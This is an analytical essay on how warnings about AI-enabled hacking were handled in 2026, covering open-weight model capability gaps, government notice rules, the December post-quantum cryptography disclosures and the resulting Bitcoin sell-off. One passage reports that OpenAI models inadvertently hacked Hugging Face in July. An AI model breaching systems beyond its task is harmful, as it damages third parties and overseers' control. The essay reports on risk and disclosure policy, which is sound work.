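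How soon that happens depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute estimate that they trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. If Mythos Preview's lead was also four to seven months, free equivalents would have appeared between August and November. Its lead may have been longer, because it was so far ahead of trend. The September poll was therefore too early to be much evidence of what happens once everyone has an equivalent model.

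Even if the danger turns out to have been small, the response was not very expensive. The credits and donations came to at most $104 million. If a single large attack would cost the world $10 billion, a programme with slightly more than a 1% chance of preventing one would be worth that price. Many of the flaws needed fixing anyway, since other models could find them. The central banks mostly held meetings. The larger burden may have fallen on ordinary customers, who had to wait for a model they could have used for harmless work.

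The April warning was exaggerated in places but not premature. If criminals might be able to exploit a danger within months, defenders have to hear about it before it appears in surveys.

Later warnings were vaguer. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in a joint statement in June, intelligence agencies told governments and businesses that the timeline was "not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In late August the estimate was still "months". These warnings gave no end date, so nobody can judge them right or wrong, and people who hear them repeatedly have some reason to stop listening.

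The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI admitted the day before the letter that it could have reacted sooner. Giving defenders a head start over criminals would not have prevented this kind of accident.

### The rules that followed

American officials already had some influence over the release of Mythos. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Reuters reported that by early May the White House was considering rules for how companies release new models after safety testing.

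The result was an order of 2 June 2026, which provides for developers to voluntarily give the US government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. European and Californian laws are binding, but they differ in what they cover and whom developers must inform.

| Rule | Who gets notice | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | The US government | Up to 30 days before release | No |
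| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Within two weeks of the developer learning that training has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California's SB 53, on internal use | The state's emergency services office | Normally every three months | Yes, for large developers |
| California's SB 53, on new models | The public | By the time of release | Yes |

The European notice can come earliest, possibly before training ends, but its trigger is a compute figure, which is a poor measure of a model's hacking ability. The Californian reports on internal use cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Officials who read them may learn that a company is worried, but hospitals and schools won't.

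None of these rules entitled the public to hear about Mythos before 7 April. People learned about it 12 days earlier because of the leak.

The American order would also have left the government without access for part of the time Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally. That use began at least six weeks before the announcement, so if officials had received access 30 days before the announcement, the model would already have been in use for at least 12 days. Anthropic says it spoke to American officials before the announcement, but it hasn't said how long before.

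Notice to a government helps others only if the government passes it on. In April, officials quickly passed it on to the largest banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Smaller organisations had to rely on the news and software updates.

Companies have begun to restrict access to a model's dangerous abilities while releasing the rest of it. In September OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model widely and that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives defenders some time without making everyone else wait, if the safeguards on the public version hold.

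### The cryptography warning of December

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact exchange secrets and check each other's identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer would break the most widely used systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards based on different problems, and organisations have been planning to switch to them.

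In July 2026 Anthropic showed that AI could help to break cryptographic systems. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature system, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could discuss them openly with little risk.

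The December discoveries did concern systems in use, and the companies handled them very differently. The public learned about them in pieces.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies; eight technology companies supported the call |
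| 3 December | Bitcoin fell by about 13% |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses |
| 7 December | Bitcoin was back above $48,000, after a low of about $41,000 |

In their statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months". They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates, and did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

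Some others had heard earlier. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said his company had also been briefed. He could not give details, but advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

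Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't calculate how much warning time the public lost. The delay before the public heard was about three months if the first discovery came in September, or a few weeks if it came in November. A few weeks is not excessive for checking a result and briefing a government.

Some of this secrecy was justified, because anyone who knows which algorithm has a weakness knows where to look for it. But the benefit is probably temporary, since two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. The companies made a similar point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement may also have prompted others to look for weaknesses, as Howard feared with GPT-2.

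### How the warning became confusing

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay describe the week in *The world is not ending* (2026), written for Axios. Rumours were already circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption. Anthropic's attack on the post-quantum standards came next, though independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later, the government told everyone to adopt post-quantum standards quickly.

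Many readers connected the NSA's advice to Anthropic's papers on those standards, as Otto (2026) did on 2 December in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. On 5 December the companies said the discoveries behind the warning had nothing to do with the papers. The papers cast some doubt on the new standards, while the secret discoveries were a reason to abandon older systems, so a security manager who mixed them up might have decided to wait.

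Official statements added to the confusion. On the same day, the NSA wrote of a "significant threat" and joined two other US bodies in stating that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the joint statement in *Feds*. The two descriptions are compatible, because a problem can be serious over several years without being urgent today, but people had to work this out for themselves. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still thought businesses should move quickly.

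The companies might have avoided much of this by saying in their first announcement, on 2 December, that the weaknesses were separate from the recent papers and did not affect the new standards. They said both three days later without revealing their methods, so secrecy about the methods can't explain the delay.

### Why Bitcoin fell

This news threatened Bitcoin more than most assets, because its owners prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures. On 3 December its price fell as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). The head of research at the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of that day's selling to the NSA's warning.

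Berkowitz (2026), in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, reports that the price fell 29%, from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December. The worst of the fall came on the evening of Friday 4 December, when the price dropped about 10% in half an hour. All cryptocurrencies together lost $203 billion in 24 hours.

The sell-off was partly panic, but selling was not irrational, even if the discovery later proves irrelevant to Bitcoin. Investors had just heard from a well-informed executive that they should assume elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin depends on, was affected. Bitcoin is also harder to fix than a company's computers, because thousands of independent users have to agree on a change.

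Borrowed money made the fall worse. Many crypto investors buy with loans, and when prices drop, lenders force them to sell. More than 500,000 traders had faced forced sales by early Saturday, so not all of the selling was panic. A market with less borrowing would probably have fallen less on the same news.

By 7 December, Bitcoin's price had recovered to just over $48,000, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026). It had regained about a third of what it had lost since 1 December. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose that week, although they had fallen in March on the news about Mythos. Investors seem to have tried to work out who would gain or lose from each warning, with varying success.

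A US official told Axios that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food. The visible rush was among investors, which fits disaster researchers' finding that the general public rarely panics.

Complete silence might have delayed the fall, but the rumours had started before the NSA spoke. The Financial Times reported the companies' role on 3 December, two days before they confirmed it. If the whole story had come out through a leak, investors would have had even less information.

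### What preparation the notice allowed

The cryptography warning was vaguer than the one about Mythos, yet organisations could do more with it on their own. Engineers could replace RSA or elliptic curves with an existing post-quantum standard without knowing the secret details of how someone might break the old systems, whereas programmers have to know what a browser flaw is before they can fix it.

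OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, and earlier for the most critical systems. They know exactly what the weaknesses are, so the earlier deadline is better evidence of how serious the problem is than their reassurances are. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also promised to help others switch.

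It's too early to know how many others will follow. Much of the work had also begun before the warning. An American executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and Google was aiming for 2029. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA told operators to list the cryptography they use, find equipment they can't update and move to newer internet protocols, which is sensible advice with or without AI.

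Early notice is unusually valuable here because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Let R be the number of years an organisation needs to switch, S the number of years its messages must stay secret, and T the number of years until attackers can break the old system. Every message it sends before the switch is safe only if

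R + S ≤ T

Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch and must protect its records for ten, but the old system will last only another eight. Three plus ten is more than eight, so the hospital is already too late to protect everything. All the records it sends over the next three years will become readable while they still need to be secret. If it had heard a year earlier and started at once, it would now have only two more years of exposed records to send.

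A school that needs four months to redesign its exams can't do it with less notice. For the hospital, each month of earlier notice protects another month of records, though no realistic amount of notice would protect them all. This is a strong reason to tell people promptly about weaknesses like the one affecting the hospital, as long as they have a safe system to move to.

Organisations with little money will find it hardest to act on the warning. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, which has an interest in encouraging the switch, told Otto that critical infrastructure may lack the staff and funds to move as fast as the threat. OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves less than seven months. A small water company that read the same announcement might need years, and it learned of the problem after the US and British governments and some of the world's largest technology companies.
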